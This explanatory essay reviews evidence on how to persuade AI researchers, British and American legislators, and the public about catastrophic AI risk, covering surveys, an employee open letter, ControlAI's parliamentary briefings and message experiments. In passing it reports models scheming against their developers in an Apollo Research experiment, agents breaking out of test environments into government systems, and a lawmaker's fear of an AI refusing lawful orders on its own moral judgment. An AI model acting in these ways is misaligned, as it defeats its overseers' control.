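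Field also tried teaching participants a little by having each read one of four short texts, chosen at random: Russell's essay from the 2022 pilot, an older warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a dramatic near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. Worry rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 per text, which is too few to detect a modest difference. One participant complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Unfamiliarity accompanies skepticism and may cause some of it, but nobody has shown that making people more familiar with the subject makes them less skeptical.

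### What newer surveys add

The largest recent survey seems to show that AI researchers worry little about extinction. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked respondents what one thing worried them most about AI, and analysed 4,260 completed surveys from June and July 2024. Only about 3% named existential risk and 4% named alignment or control, compared with 11% for malicious use, 9% for misinformation and 7% for jobs. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology".

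Yet in the survey by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), more than a third of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The two results are compatible, because someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry most about misinformation, which they can already see. A researcher who doesn't mention extinction may therefore be less skeptical than they seem, and asking them takes little effort.

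Researchers' skepticism also varies with where they work. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and found that academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. The sample leaned towards people who had already thought about the subject, because some had published on it and others came through a training programme for safety researchers.

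Interviewees explained the divide in several ways. One doctoral student said that academics who raise such scenarios risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A former company researcher attributed the divide to first-hand experience of how fast systems had improved. Skeptics replied that companies answer to investors and have an incentive to exaggerate, and several people said that believers tend to leave universities for the companies. If all of this is true, each group's opinion partly reflects something other than the evidence.

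Field and colleagues also asked what would change people's minds. The most common answers were about coding ability, such as AI completing much longer software tasks alone, followed by demonstrations such as discovering a new algorithm. AI has passed several such milestones since 2025, so an advocate talking to an academic can start by asking which ones they were waiting for. That may resolve a disagreement about how fast AI is advancing but leave one about its dangers unresolved.

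In November 2026, Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Respondents to the earlier survey by Grace and colleagues had disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better. Opinion has probably moved, but different people answered different questions in the two surveys, and researchers can want a slowdown because they worry about jobs or cyberattacks.

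### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It warned of "a real risk" that automated AI research would speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing that research. The letter had 1,134 signatories that day, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google (akrolsmir, 2026), and 1,324 by early August (Willison, 2026).

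The wording of the frontier lab employees' open letter made it easy to sign. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that it asks only for preparation, avoids the words "pause" and "slowdown", and does not spell out the existential threat. The letter gives a mechanism, which the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement did not, but unlike that statement it does not name extinction. Nate Soares objected that the public can take phrases such as "emerging risks" to mean hacking incidents, while signatories are thinking of AI replacing humanity. thezvi agrees that the ambiguity is deliberate, and defends it as necessary to get so many signatures.

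The signatories' comments show that people with very different views accepted that wording. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not believe the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that pacing AI could do more harm than good without proper care, and signed so that any attempt would at least be well planned. Another Anthropic employee, Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, called building things smarter than humans without knowing how to control them "an insane and suicidal thing to do". Ullas Gargi of Meta cited the ozone treaty as a model.

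A signature therefore doesn't show how large someone thinks the risk is, or whether an argument changed their estimate. Schulman, Bowman and Carlsmith, who all signed, had written introductions to AI safety that featured in the 2022 pilot. For others, events may have mattered more than arguments. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in only a week earlier, and that one Meta engineer called it "a clear and undeniable warning sign". Alex Cloud of Anthropic wrote that a year earlier he had written his own code, but now gave Claude instructions instead.

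The number of signatures is also hard to interpret. thezvi quotes an estimate that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's signed. But many employees aren't researchers, and some of the signatories aren't either, including a recruiter. People who didn't sign may have disagreed, feared for their jobs or never seen the letter. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, which made signing safer for their staff and may have made it feel expected.

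The letter is still useful against the claim that only outsiders worry, because the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it. It will be less useful with someone like Lambert, who already accepts that the fear is sincere.

### Choosing the author, the detail and the opening

An advocate choosing something for a researcher to read should probably pick an author who does similar work. Participants in the pilot asked for this, and those in Field's survey rated Russell's essay the most convincing of the four texts. The evidence is thin, because Field found no statistically significant difference in how much the texts changed beliefs, and Russell's essay ranked only in the middle in the pilot. An academic who distrusts AI companies may also prefer a professor to a company scientist, even though the scientist has better access to the systems.

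Technical detail should include an experiment that the reader can criticise and a question they could work on. Pilot participants wanted empirical evidence, and those of Gates's interviewees who might have considered alignment research usually needed to learn more or to have a more specific problem. The UK AI Security Institute's replays suit readers who train language models, because the advocate can ask what kind of training would produce the gap between Mythos 5's answers and its behaviour. But nobody has compared the same argument with and without such an experiment, and an expert reader will quickly find the weaknesses in a poor one.

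There is little reason to insist on a very short text. Participants in the pilot liked a 48-minute talk second best, and the best sign of a lasting effect comes from conversations of up to an hour. But these participants had agreed to give their time, unlike a busy colleague. A few pages with an offer to talk would suit most people better than a long report, and a conversation lets the advocate find out which premise the researcher rejects.

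Automated AI research looks like a more promising opening claim than extinction. Most of the interviewees in 2025 already took it seriously, and more than a thousand company employees signed a letter that used it as a starting point. Malicious use is a safer start with an academic who doubts explosive growth, since it was the most common worry in the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues. None of these studies tested opening claims against each other. A gentle opening also has the same problem as Steinhardt's posts, because the reader may agree with everything and never reach the disputed part. The advocate should state the claim about catastrophe plainly later in the same text, even if some readers like the text less.

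## Briefing legislators

Unlike machine-learning researchers, most legislators can't judge an advocate's technical claims, and they have little time to learn how. A British MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom deal mainly with constituents' problems, and some members of the House of Lords have no staff at all. The best-documented attempt to persuade legislators about AI risk is the British campaign by ControlAI, a non-profit that wants governments to ban superintelligence. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) describes how the campaign works.

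### What happens in a briefing

ControlAI started in late 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. García Martínez first looked for parliamentarians who were already interested in AI, which was slow, and then wrote to many others without an introduction. More accepted than expected. García Martínez sent friendly reminders to those who didn't answer, because busy politicians often reply only to whatever is at the top of their inbox.

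By mid-May 2025 García Martínez had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians from several parties. About a third were from the House of Commons, a third from the House of Lords, and a third from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures combined. About 80–85% of the parliamentarians knew AI mostly from occasionally using chatbots. One staff member said that ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes, and that even those weren't very good.

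A briefing takes 45 minutes and goes roughly like this:

1. The campaigners show the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction, with its list of signatories, and say who Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are.
2. They ask what could be worrying these people, and explain how companies make AI. Their slogan is "AI is grown, not built". Engineers write ordinary software line by line, but an AI system learns from data, and its makers can't easily tell how it works.
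3. They give an example of misbehaviour, such as a 2024 experiment by Apollo Research in which models schemed against their developers. They bring newspaper articles too, which parliamentarians often ask to keep.
4. They compare AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, using the safety-standards argument, and cite a poll they ran with YouGov in which 87% of people wanted developers to prove that systems are safe before release.
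5. They ask the parliamentarian to support a public statement, and whether a colleague might also like a briefing.

The campaigners bring up scenarios such as an AI escaping from its developers late in a briefing, if at all, because these sound abrupt to people who don't know the reasoning behind them. They also avoid technical terms and dense arguments, because a politician who supports a campaign has to explain why to constituents and journalists, and can't do that with an argument they only half remember.

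Some objections rest on a parliamentarian's unstated belief. One parliamentarian said that a company's board would stop it from building anything too dangerous, because "that is what boards are for!" García Martínez suggests asking whether boards always prevent harm. This question restarts the conversation, but a thoughtful skeptic could answer that courts, insurers and regulators also restrain companies, so the advocate must also explain why all of them might fail.

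The request at the end of the briefing also matters. One parliamentarian interrupted an explanation to say, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." García Martínez now tells legislators earlier in the meeting what they can do.

### Leading with expert authority

When a campaigner tells legislators that AI could cause extinction, they naturally ask how, and the campaigner, who usually isn't a scientist, has to make the whole case alone. Showing them who signed the 2023 statement lets the campaigner attribute the claim to people who built the technology. Legislators have to rely on experts to vote on most technical subjects, such as vaccines and reactors. The names also get them to listen to the explanation that follows.

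Some parliamentarians object that the heads of AI companies exaggerate the danger to attract investment, since a technology that could end the world must be powerful. García Martínez calls this a fair concern and gives two replies. Independent scientists have issued the same warnings, and Hinton left Google to speak about the danger. Current and former employees have also spoken out, some of them risking millions of dollars in shares.

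These are good replies to the charge about money, because people who lose money by speaking out are unlikely to be doing it for profit. They don't answer Lambert's doubts about the laboratories' culture. An advocate who expects the objection could leave out the company heads and rely on the scientists. The list would look less impressive, but the listener would have less reason to discount it.

Disagreement among experts is harder to deal with. The House of Lords Library told peers in January 2026 that experts did not think existing AI could undermine human control, and that they disagreed about when, if ever, this would become a significant risk. In October, *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for MPs, still described disagreement about what the risks are and how likely they are. A lawmaker who has seen only names from one side may feel misled on learning that someone as eminent as LeCun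 thinks the opposite, so the advocate should mention him first.

It is also unclear whether the method works elsewhere. In one poll, expert opinion did worst of the arguments, and telling people about the scientific consensus on climate change hardly affected how worried they were. ControlAI's briefings differ from both because a campaigner is in the room to answer questions, so they don't rely on experts' names alone to persuade.

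### Keeping the word "extinction"

When ControlAI showed its statement to some staffers and MPs, they all predicted that nobody would sign anything with the word "extinction" in it. The campaign kept the word because leading experts describe the danger that way, García Martínez explains in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, and because it would take much more than a few early opinions to justify dropping a core message. By February 2026, more than 100 parliamentarians had signed.

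The advisers were wrong that nobody would sign. But ControlAI didn't offer any lawmakers a version without the word "extinction", so it can't know whether the word attracted signatures, put people off or made no difference.

The statement is also easier to sign than it sounds. It begins by reporting that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority. They have said this, so an MP can accept that part without agreeing with them. It then praises specialised AI for science and medicine, and says that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. Finally, the signatories ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI. Labour made that promise in its 2024 manifesto, so a Labour MP could sign mainly to support party policy. Only the sentence about security commits signatories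 to a view about superintelligence, and it includes no claim about how likely anyone is to build it.

Supporters back the campaign for more than one reason. In an interview for *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026), Luciana Berger, a Labour peer and one of the campaign's leading voices, called superintelligence an existential risk. She also complained that Britain depends entirely on American and Chinese models, and wanted serious investment in British AI. Someone could share that second concern without believing that AI threatens anyone's survival.

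Keeping the word is more honest, since lawmakers then know what the campaigners really fear. One commenter on *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* was glad that ControlAI had stopped focusing on deepfakes, saying that campaigns about current issues often turn into dishonest scaremongering. But the commenter thought it was still unclear whether demanding a moratorium on superintelligence works better than making more modest requests, such as stronger support for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

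The same standard of honesty applies to the remedy. The statement asks for regulation, but ControlAI wants a ban, and García Martínez says that conversations moved towards a ban as parliamentarians came to understand the problem. ControlAI argues for the ban openly, but a lawmaker should still hear about it before signing the milder statement.

### Counting the signatures

| Date | Meetings | Result |
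|---|---|---|
| Mid-May 2025 | Over 70 parliamentarians briefed | 1 in 3 of those briefed signed |
| February 2026 | 140 introductory briefings, 14 of them with staff only | Over 100 supporters |
| 5 May 2026 | Over 160 | 125 signatories; 48.5% of those not already supporters signed |

The last row comes from an assessment by lgonza and a co-author. The 48.5% success rate counts only politicians who did not support the campaign before their meeting, and excludes anyone who signed by email or agreed in person before the briefing began. Dividing 125 signatures by 160 meetings gives 78%, which isn't a success rate because some people signed without a meeting.

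Even if all 160 meetings had been with new people, a rate of 48.5% would account for only about 78 of the 125 signatures, so roughly 45 or more must have come some other way. Lgonza and the co-author attribute only five to ten signatures to the roughly 10,000 emails that members of the public sent through ControlAI's website. Most of the others may have come through colleagues who had already signed.

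The success rate also seems to have risen a lot. If a third of the first 70 lawmakers signed (about 23), the next 90 meetings would have had to produce about 55 signatures, a rate of about 60%. The two rates use different definitions, so the comparison is rough. But García Martínez recommends keeping about 80% of a pitch the same from one meeting to the next, so better arguments probably don't explain all of the rise. García Martínez says the first signatures were the hardest to get, and that after 40 or 50, supporters began introducing colleagues, who found it easier to join people they trusted. The spread of sexualised deepfakes and the speed of AI progress also helped. This suggests that who else has signed and what is in the news can matter as much as what the campaigner says.

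The figures come from Lgonza and a co-author, who want the campaign to succeed. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff helped to found, and ControlAI had the chance to comment on their draft. They disclose this and list many of the weaknesses in their evidence. Nobody has compared the lawmakers ControlAI briefed with a similar group it chose not to brief, so some signatories might have reached the same view from the news. People who accept a 45-minute meeting about AI are probably more open-minded about it than people who ignore the invitation. More than nine in ten British parliamentarians have not signed.

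### Comparison with other campaigns

Lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. The yearly rates below divide each total by the length of the campaign.

| Campaign | Recruits | Time | Per year | What they agreed to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Big Ask (climate law) | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 118 | A parliamentary motion |
| ControlAI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | 94 | A public statement |
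| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 MPs | 12 months | 87 | Support for a referendum |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature) | 246 MPs and peers | 5.5 years | 45 | Support for a particular bill |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | About 50 MPs | 3 years | 17 | Open letters |
| Results UK (international development) | 375 parliamentarians | 40 years | 9 | Membership of parliamentary groups |
| Conservative Environment Network | 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years | 9 | Broad principles |
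| Palestine Solidarity Campaign | 1,152 local councillors | 2 months | – | An online pledge |
| Greenpeace's Climate Vote | 223,737 voters | 12 months | – | A voting pledge |

They conclude that ControlAI recruited parliamentarians about as fast as any of the other campaigns. It had about three full-time staff on the work and no help from insiders, celebrities or existing public concern. The other campaigns were all well known and fairly successful, so the comparison is demanding.

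But the result depends on which campaigns and politicians are counted. Two of the eight campaigns didn't recruit parliamentarians. ControlAI's total includes 32 members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, and only about half of the remaining 93 are MPs. ControlAI therefore recruited about 35 MPs a year, the same rate as Zero Hour and well under half that of the People's Pledge. Zero Hour's average also covers more than five years, so it may have recruited faster at the start. A fairer comparison would use the first 16 months of every campaign.

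The efficiency claim has a similar problem. ControlAI signed up about 31 parliamentarians a year for each full-time person doing the work. Zero Hour had one or two such people, so its figure is between 22 and 45. It also had about 75,000 registered supporters, many of whom could press their own MPs.

The Big Ask led to the Climate Change Act of 2008, and the People's Pledge contributed to the referendum on leaving the European Union. Both campaigns talked to politicians and also built public support. ControlAI had not brought about any law.

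One reason may be that ControlAI mostly meets backbenchers, who have little control over what the government proposes. Lgonza and the co-author counted at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and industry from October 2024 to December 2025, and about one with ControlAI. At the science department, industry outnumbered everyone else by 8.7 to 1. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings there, compared with 28 for all organisations outside industry. The comparison with ControlAI isn't quite fair, since it was aiming at Parliament, and a minister can meet a company without agreeing with it. But ministers had far more opportunity to hear the industry's side.

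### What followed in Parliament

The House of Lords held two debates on the subject in January 2026. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, based the first on a warning from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, about future AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". The second was about an international moratorium on superintelligence. On 26 January the government told the Lords that people were still debating what superintelligence meant and whether it was achievable, according to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026).

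On 18 March a cross-party group of MPs proposed an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, drafted it with the campaign's help. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened large-scale loss of life or serious damage to infrastructure or national security. MPs had not considered it by early May. On 30 November the government was still promising to pass the bill (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

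In September Sobel introduced a bill, written by ControlAI, that would make developing superintelligence a crime and require the government to seek a global ban. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes him comparing such a system to "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres" and urging colleagues to "take back control", a slogan from the campaign to leave the European Union. Sobel was arguing from a shared premise, since hardly any MP wants a hostile power on British soil. But an MP who doubts that AI could become such a power would still need a reason to believe it could.

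More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister to support the bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government refused, but it was reportedly exploring narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Bills like Sobel's rarely become law without the government's support.

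Concern in Parliament grew in November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in Britain's protection against AI risks, including the lack of a "power to stop". The committee based its case on agents that had broken out of test environments and entered government systems, and argued that people won't adopt AI they don't trust. Someone who cares only about economic growth could accept that last argument for regulation. The next day, Ben Lake of the Welsh party Plaid Cymru led the main Commons chamber's first debate on regulating advanced AI. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) reports that Lake cited the same kind of incident, along with a warning an Anthropic engineer gave when leaving the company.

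On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that AI was nearing "a dangerous tipping point". He called for international agreement that humans must always keep control of it, but did not propose a ban. Asked about his reasons, he pointed to AISI, the leading AI companies and other heads of government (transcript in Byrne 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He also said that more AI-assisted cyberattacks had been reported in November than in the previous six months combined.

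ControlAI may have helped make Burnham more receptive, since it had briefed the prime minister's office months earlier and its supporters kept raising the subject. But Burnham mostly credits official advisers, company leaders and events. His account supports leading with expert authority, though the experts who mattered most worked for the government. They were also frank about their uncertainty. Self (2026), in *Burnham*, quotes AISI's letter to him, in which they "remain highly uncertain" but believe AI's abilities could outpace people's capacity to control it.

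### Lawmakers with concerns of their own

ControlAI brings the same message to every meeting. On 16 April 2026, a US House subcommittee invited AI executives, academics and policy experts to a roundtable on AI and American power. The lawmakers there brought a message of their own, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Dave Min's office.

James Walkinshaw, a Democrat, worried that federal workers were giving sensitive data to chatbots. William Timmons, a Republican, asked about banning pornographic deepfakes of real people. Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, brought up AI's energy use and its role in the war with Iran. Eric Burlison, a Republican, mostly admired the technology and asked how congressional districts could attract AI companies. An advocate who gave all four the same talk about extinction would have ignored what each wanted to discuss.

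John McGuire, another Republican, feared that an AI system might refuse to let American forces take lethal action because it judged the action immoral. This fear is close to the safety argument, because an AI that overrides its users is out of their control even if its motives are good. An advocate could start there and ask what would happen if the AI's motives were bad. An advocate couldn't do the same with Timmons's question, because deepfakes come from AI doing what its users ask.

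Eli Crane, a Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether the AI race might mean "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Companies had recently disclosed that their models could break into major institutions, and many of the lawmakers were worried about this. The discussion shows that some legislators had begun to consider catastrophe without a campaigner prompting them, so it makes sense to ask about their concerns before starting a prepared talk. García Martínez gives similar advice. The discussion doesn't show which approach persuades better, since it was a single event in another country and nobody measured views before or after.

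Robert Atkinson, founder of a technology think tank, answered Crane, "I don't think it's going to kill us." He then urged the government to fund AI safety research seriously, because people need to know much more about how the models work. An advocate could work with Atkinson to get that research funded without changing his mind about extinction, but would have to change it to win his support for a ban on superintelligence.

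## Choosing a message for the general public

Legislators pay attention to what voters care about, so some campaigners try to persuade the public first. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI to see which ones Americans found most likely to move them to act. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. Trippenbach and colleagues therefore advise campaigners to begin with harms people already recognise.

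### The message test

The survey ran online on 20 and 21 October 2025, with 1,063 respondents. The researchers wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four of these messages, chosen at random, and picked the most and the least compelling. The researchers were interested in actions such as signing a petition or contacting a representative.

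| Theme | Overall result | Who responded to it most |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Best | People aged 65 and over |
| Children | Also strong, and the most consistent across its three messages | People aged 65 and over, women |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Trump voters, the oldest respondents |
| Mental health | Often picked as least compelling | People aged 35 to 44 |
| Inequality | Often picked as least compelling | People aged 25 to 34 |
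| Existential risk | Worst | People aged 18 to 24, who still ranked it fourth of six |

Three messages are a small sample of a theme. One message lowered the mental health score considerably: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." People picked the other two mental health messages as best about as often as worst. Different extinction messages might also have scored differently, though probably not well enough to beat the messages about jobs.

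All four researchers work for organisations with an interest in the subject. Two are at the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to press for rules on AI. One is at Blue State, an agency that designs campaigns, and another at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. Seismic had already identified jobs and relationships as promising themes in a June 2025 survey. But the researchers also write that they themselves were moved by warnings of mortal danger, so they weren't simply confirming their own preferences.

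### How best-worst scaling works

The method is called best-worst scaling, or MaxDiff. Suppose 100 people see the same four messages. The figures here are invented.

| Message | Picked as best | Picked as worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could take your job | 40 | 10 | +0.30 |
| AI could harm your children | 30 | 10 | +0.20 |
| Terrorists could use AI to build a weapon | 20 | 30 | −0.10 |
| AI could cause human extinction | 10 | 50 | −0.40 |

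The simplest score is:

(times picked as best − times picked as worst) / times shown

Asking people to pick the best and worst of four messages has an advantage over asking them to rate each one from one to five. Many people rate everything a four or a five, whereas picking makes them choose between the messages. The two picks also show how a person orders the messages in five of the six possible pairs, leaving only the two middle messages unranked.

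But the scores always add up to zero, because every "best" comes with a "worst". Some messages must therefore score below zero even if all of them are excellent. The scores in the table could be the same whether each message would double the number of people who write to their representative or have no effect at all.

Trippenbach and colleagues' respondents were predicting their own behaviour, which people often do badly. The researchers didn't measure beliefs before and after reading, include a control group that read nothing, or count signatures on a petition. Someone who already fears for their job, and so least needs persuading, may pick the jobs message because they agree with it.

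In the researchers' own sources, around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI when pollsters ask about one worry at a time. In Seismic's survey, 57% were concerned about jobs. So people may worry about both and still choose jobs when they have to pick one.

It is also unclear whether the winning theme leads to action. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely connected the threat with politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain.

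### Three psychological explanations

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three reasons why extinction messages fail. They acknowledge that they borrowed all three from research on other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence about AI.

One possible reason people dismiss the message is that they avoid reminders of death. According to terror management theory, such reminders make people defend their self-esteem and their existing view of the world. For *Many Labs 4* (2022), Klein and colleagues repeated one of the theory's classic experiments in 17 laboratories with about 1,550 people and could not reproduce the effect, with or without help from the original researchers. Some defenders of the theory dispute the analysis.

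Research on frightening messages is more encouraging for people who want to talk about extinction. In 2015 Tannenbaum and colleagues combined results from more than 27,000 people and found that appeals to fear generally change attitudes, intentions and behaviour, especially when the message also includes something people can do. There may be a limit, since a study of 418 British people found that fear about climate change was correlated with more support for climate policies but dread with less, though it didn't show that either emotion caused the difference.

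In *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, researchers at Rethink Priorities asked people who disagreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk to explain why. The most common reason, given by 36% of them, was that other priorities mattered more. People might not notice or admit a defensive reaction to death, but their disagreement can be explained without assuming one.

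The second explanation is that people underestimate exponential growth. Psychologists have found this mistake repeatedly since the 1970s, even among highly educated people. For example, something that doubles every year is 1,024 times larger after ten years, but a person who extends the first year's increase in a straight line expects it to be 11 times larger. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Lammers and colleagues found that correcting this mistake made Americans more supportive of social distancing.

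Nobody seems to have run the equivalent experiment on AI. Some people who doubt explosive progress also already understand exponential growth. Erdil, for example, doubts that AI will soon start improving itself that fast, and a lesson about doubling wouldn't address his objection.

The third explanation is that extinction by AI has no connection with anyone's own life. Trippenbach and colleagues cite the self-reference effect, people's tendency to remember information better when they relate it to themselves. The effect is well established, but it concerns memory, and a memorable message isn't necessarily persuasive. The researchers also attribute the supposed success of *The Day After* to viewers' memories of the Second World War, although the film hardly changed viewers' opinions.

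In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one story about AI harm. Every story raised concern, but stories about an identifiable victim raised it more than stories about statistics. This supports being concrete, though the researchers attribute the difference to how vivid the stories were, not to whether the reader was personally at risk.

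Another, simpler explanation for the ranking is that people think job losses are more likely than extinction. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, found that Americans consistently rated AI's immediate harms as more likely than catastrophic ones. Preferring the message about jobs for that reason isn't a bias. An advocate who thinks people are wrong about this needs to give them evidence about how likely these harms are.

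### Experiments in which extinction warnings worked

Several studies have tested warnings about extinction, and they mostly find that the warnings raise people's concern. Georgiadis (2023), in *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public*, ran ten surveys of 50 people each. Participants read an article or watched a video, such as a CNN clip about Stephen Hawking's warning. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% beforehand to 20.3% afterwards. Videos had a larger effect than articles.

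Georgiadis did the work for the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise public awareness of such risks. The study had no control group, and people who answer the same question twice within minutes can easily guess how the researcher hopes their answers will change. Georgiadis didn't check whether the effect lasted. Wilson's small pilot had the same problem. After about three minutes with material on catastrophic risks, 79% of participants said they had become more concerned, but they were judging their own change of mind.

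A better-designed experiment, for a master's dissertation at Oxford, randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three groups each read a different article about AI catastrophe, and the fourth read none. All three articles explained that people might misuse powerful AI or lose control of it. One was frightening, one focused on promising ways to reduce the risk, and one moved from fear to hope.

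The frightening article raised people's estimate of the existential risk most. Among its readers, 9% gave the highest answer on a seven-point scale, compared with 2% of the control group. It also produced the most support for a six-month pause on some AI development. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, the hopeful one most. The differences among the three were small enough to be due to chance, so the experiment is weak evidence that a hopeful message works better than a frightening one. Readers of the hopeful article were more likely to think regulation would work and found the article more credible, which would explain any advantage it has.

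This experiment used only one article of each kind, so something other than the tone may have caused the differences. It also tested many outcomes at once. But unlike the message test, it had a control group, and warnings about catastrophe changed what people believed and which policies they supported.

These results are consistent with the ranking, because a warning about extinction can raise concern about extinction and still seem less compelling than a warning about jobs. The ranking is evidence of which topic people would rather hear about. The experiments tested how a text affects readers who didn't choose the topic. A campaign needs a topic people want to hear about as well as a text that affects them, since few people finish an article that doesn't interest them.

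### Putting the two kinds of message in order

An advocate can also start with everyday harms before raising larger ones. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious tried this with focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. It used dial tests, in which people turn a dial to show how they feel about a message as they hear it. The script began with jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved on to catastrophe, and ended with specific rules.

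In the first round, the script supported the part about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. Before the second round, the full story of the Hugging Face break-in came out, and the researchers replaced the executives' warnings with an account of it. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes "a sizable persuasive effect" in which participants stopped treating the future dangers as implausible scaremongering.

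This is some of the most direct evidence that an observed event can make an abstract risk believable to people who don't follow AI, but it comes from a few focus groups. The researchers also changed other parts of the script between rounds, including adding a line admitting that the risk sounds like science fiction, and the news was different by then. No group heard the second script without the break-in. Trippenbach and colleagues could not have tested the incident, because they ran their survey nine months before it.

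Participants in the first round supported six specific policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government testing, mandatory incident reporting and a way to switch AI off in a crisis. Conservatives disliked "more regulation" in general but were more open to specific rules.

### Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

Critics such as Grossman worry that talk of extinction draws attention away from people AI is already harming. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in 2024 in three experiments with 10,800 participants, mostly in the United States. One group saw five headlines about existential risk, another saw headlines about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third saw headlines about AI's benefits, and a control group saw none.

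Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, they slightly increased it. In the second, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and it didn't reappear in the larger third experiment.

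So people don't seem to have a fixed amount of worry to divide among risks. But the critics' best argument was about legislators' time and researchers' money, which are limited. If a parliament spends an afternoon on superintelligence, it has one less afternoon for deepfakes, even if every voter cares about both. An experiment on headlines can't test that argument. A recent review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), likewise treats the finding as evidence about individuals that leaves open what happens to funding and regulators' attention.

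### Facts and tailoring

Whatever the theme, an advocate has to decide how much evidence to include and how far to adapt it to the listener. Two large projects tested these choices by having AI models try to persuade people. Neither was about AI risk, so their results may not apply to it.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers told the models to use one of eight strategies. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points more than no persuasion. Those told to focus on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6 points, 27% more. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

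Adapting the argument to the person added only 0.43 points on average. Models that used moral reframing, which means recasting an argument in terms of the listener's own values, did worse than those with no particular strategy. These results are some evidence against the advice to argue from shared premises. But arguing from shared premises isn't quite the same as moral reframing, because an advocate can start from a fact the listener accepts, such as the Hugging Face break-in, without mentioning values.

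One kind of tailoring gave the model the participant's own explanation of their view, which is close to asking a skeptic for their reasons. It still added less than a point. But the comparison may understate the value of asking, because participants in the untailored conversations could also explain their views as they talked.

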